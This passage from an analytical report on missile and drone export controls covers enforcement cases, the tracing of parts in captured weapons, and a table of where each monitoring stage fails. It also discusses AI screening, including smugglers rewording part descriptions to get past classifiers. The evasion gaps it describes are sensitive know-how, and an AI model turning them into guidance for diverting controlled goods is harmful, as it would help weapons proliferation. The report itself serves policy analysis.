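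In 2021 the US committee that reviews foreign investment asked an investment firm owned by a Ukrainian-born businessman to sell its stake of about half in Firefly, an American maker of small launchers. Firefly's rocket falls into Category I, but the company had broken no known rule. Héau and Brockmann suggest that officials may have feared a leak of rocket technology if Russia invaded Ukraine, where Firefly had a research centre. The case matters to firms that depend on venture capital because an owner can gain access to designs without an export that a licensing officer would see.

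The 3D Systems investigation started after a customer reported a problem and a federal agent visited the company. None of the other cases began with a customs inspection either.

More recent American enforcement has also relied on companies reporting themselves. In August 2024 RTX, which owns the missile maker Raytheon, agreed to a $200 million settlement over 750 alleged ITAR violations, including employees taking laptops with controlled data to Russia and Iran. The same month TE Connectivity agreed to pay $5.8 million for sending wires, connectors and sensors to buyers tied to Chinese hypersonic and drone programmes. Both companies had reported themselves, but Cadence, which makes chip-design software, had not. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

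All three are large, established companies. Records based on self-reporting overstate the share of violations at firms with good compliance departments, because those firms notice their mistakes. A young drone or AI company may have no penalties because it is careful or because nobody is checking for violations.

### Tracing parts in captured weapons

Investigators can also trace components from captured weapons. They take a drone or missile apart, photograph the markings on its components and ask each manufacturer who bought that batch. They often can't trace a part beyond a distributor that sold it legally and kept no record of the next buyer.

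In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, most of them from American companies. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents captured weapons, found that Iranian drones were similarly dependent on foreign components. In early 2024 it examined a North Korean ballistic missile that Russia had fired at Ukraine and documented 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of which carried American companies' brands. Most of the date codes were from 2021 to 2023, so North Korea had obtained recent parts after more than fifteen years under UN sanctions.

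The brand on a chip is not evidence that the manufacturer broke the law, because companies sell such parts by the million for cars and household appliances. A broker can buy a few thousand without attracting attention.

Tracing components can still lead to individuals. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the FBI linked its navigation unit to an Iranian company. US prosecutors charged the company's founder and an employee of an American chip maker that December. Italy arrested the founder but released him the following month, and he returned to Iran.

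China's November 2026 controls on drone parts will show whether tracing parts can also reduce their supply. The controls cover engines, electric motors and speed controllers, and Russia uses some of these engines in the Shahed-type drones it assembles in Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine had given China detailed information about the parts and their manufacturers. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner welcomed the rules but said they left out some critical components.

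The rules could have a large effect, because China reportedly supplies nearly 90% of the sanctioned technology that Russia considers critical. They could also have no effect if officials approve the applications or if Russian buyers use intermediaries in other countries. Drone wreckage should eventually show whether the rules worked. If drones that fall in late 2027 still contain Chinese engines made after November 2026, engines are getting past the controls. If the engines are old stock or come from elsewhere, the controls have at least forced a change.

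### Monitoring a licensed export

A missile or drone that a government has approved for export can go through several checks, and each misses something different.

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Officials check the buyer's address, business and stated use, sometimes with a visit | Front companies and implausible orders | A genuine buyer who later changes the use |
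| At the border | Customs officers compare the goods with the papers | Mislabelled or unlicensed goods | Emailed files, and parts that need no licence |
| On delivery | Officials confirm that the goods reached the named user | Shipments diverted on the way | Resale after the visit |
| In storage | Inspectors count weapons by serial number | Missing weapons | Copied designs, and weapons the user says it has fired |
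| Inside the company | Staff classify products, screen customers and keep records | Honest mistakes and listed buyers | Staff who hide a sale, and buyers on no list |
| On company networks | Auditors review who opened, sent or downloaded files | Foreign log-ins and unusual downloads | Conversations, and files that nobody labelled as controlled |

A delivery check could have exposed the German company Imhausen-Chemie, which led the construction of a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya in the 1980s. According to the Wisconsin Project, the company's equipment left Hamburg officially bound for a pharmaceutical plant under construction in Hong Kong, then travelled on to Libya. An official who asked to see the Hong Kong site would have had good reason for suspicion. Many of the suppliers' sales needed no licence at the time, but after the scandal Germany tightened its law so that its citizens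 could no longer sell even simple goods to chemical weapons programmes.

The United States runs the best-known checks. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial arms sales, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales between governments, and the Commerce Department sends its own officers to inspect dual-use goods. Blue Lantern makes a few hundred checks a year, or one or two for every hundred of the about 25,000 licence applications. Officials sensibly choose the riskier cases, so nobody can use the results to estimate how often ordinary sales go wrong.

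Auditors have found serious gaps in how the Pentagon monitors exported equipment. In January 2024 its inspector general reported that serial-number inventories were overdue for $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored weapons sent to Ukraine. Officials could not show where all the weapons were, though this did not mean that any had been stolen. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not assessed whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients in Central America used their equipment only for its intended purpose. The programme had concentrated on whether recipients kept the equipment secure.

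One-way drones are especially hard to monitor because using them destroys them. If a buyer reports that it fired 200 of its 300 drones, an inspector can count the remaining 100 but cannot confirm that the buyer did not send some of the others to a neighbouring country. Inspectors also need the host government's permission to visit. China delayed American checks for long periods, until the Commerce Department announced in October 2022 that it would restrict exports to companies it could not inspect.

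Companies' screening of buyers depends on what the government publishes. The American catch-all control has covered any product, even a pencil sharpener, that the seller knows is going to a missile project. Milhollin and White report in *Missiles too Dangerous to Name* that the Commerce Department published a list of such projects in 1992 but left out many after pressure from Israel and other missile-building countries. An exporter could then supply an unlisted project and truthfully say it had not known the project involved missiles.

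For digital transfers, the most useful step is to label controlled files before anyone shares them and restrict who can open files with each label. 3D Systems had done neither properly. American rules also let companies store unclassified technical data on foreign servers, or send it through them, without a licence if they encrypt it from sender to recipient and meet certain other conditions. The recipient must still be entitled to the data.

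### AI in licence screening

Licensing offices have to handle more applications and longer control lists, but staff numbers in most countries have not kept pace. In *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, Brockmann and Héau (2025) found that few offices had adopted AI. The most concrete example was in South Korea, where a system called IXCRS makes a first classification of the many items that go into a nuclear power plant, though an official still makes the decision.

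Smugglers alter end-user certificates, for example by deleting the clause that forbids resale. Brockmann and Héau suggest that a language model trained on past licence applications could notice similarities to earlier forgeries and check an exporter's classification. But confidentiality laws may prevent a licensing office from training a model on old applications, and many government databases cannot exchange data with one another.

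Even an accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms, because illegal applications are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 25,000 applications a year conceal a diversion, and that the tool flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 diversions and about 1,250 honest applications, so roughly one flag in 32 would be correct. The tool would still help investigators by narrowing their search to about 1,300 files. Automatically approving the other 23,700 would be dangerous, because ten of them would conceal diversions.

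Companies are adopting AI faster than governments are. It can read a customer's website in a language that compliance staff don't speak, or suggest which control entry covers a product. Smugglers can use the same tools. A company that wants to avoid a licence could enter different descriptions of a rocket part into a commercial classifier until it labelled the part uncontrolled. Brockmann and Héau therefore recommend that governments use AI to test their own procedures for weaknesses before someone else exploits them.

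AI can screen only recorded transactions. It could have flagged a metre-wide steel tube bound for Iraq if the exporter had described it accurately, but it would have missed the Norwegian collaboration because nobody applied for a licence.

### Which controls have the best record

Controls have worked best on complete ballistic missiles, because few countries make them, they are hard to hide, and sales usually become known. Karp wrote that by 2012 China and Russia no longer appeared to be selling complete large ballistic missiles, although North Korea still was. Such a record can end quickly when a new supplier enters the market, as happened with armed drones.

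Controls on specialist materials also have a good record. The nozzle fabric in the Helmy case had few makers and few uses, so an unexplained order stood out. In 1987 a Pakistani-born businessman tried to buy a special hard steel in Pennsylvania for use in centrifuges, and the manufacturer alerted the authorities. But Karp cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010.

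Governments have a good record of stopping exports of production equipment only where they have agreed to control it. German officials seized missile-making machinery bound for Libya in 1991, and Libya never built a serious missile industry. But Argentina had completed its Condor II factory before the MTCR began. Bowen reports that in 1989 a Pentagon official complained that he had spent two years trying to get the Commerce Department to control the mixers used for rocket propellant. Khan's network avoided such controls by having ordinary workshops make the parts.

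Among physical goods, export controls have worked least well on common electronics, because buyers can try so many sellers. Ordinary chips have thousands of sellers, while nozzle fabric has a handful. Even if a control made each attempt to buy a part 90% likely to fail, a buyer who could try twenty independent sellers would have an 88% chance of getting it, compared with 19% for a buyer who could try only two.

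Controls on electronics can still hurt a company that wants to mass-produce weapons. One smuggled shipment is enough for a prototype, but a factory that makes thousands of drones a month needs regular deliveries at a price it can afford. Engines are easier to control than chips because they are bulky and fewer companies make them, though they are harder to control than nozzle fabric. China's new rules on engines therefore have a better chance of reducing Shahed production than Western controls on chips have had.

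Software and know-how are the hardest to control. Exporting them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and authorities cannot later seize every copy. Prosecutions may deter other employees and companies, but the Chinese university kept Soong's flight-test software.
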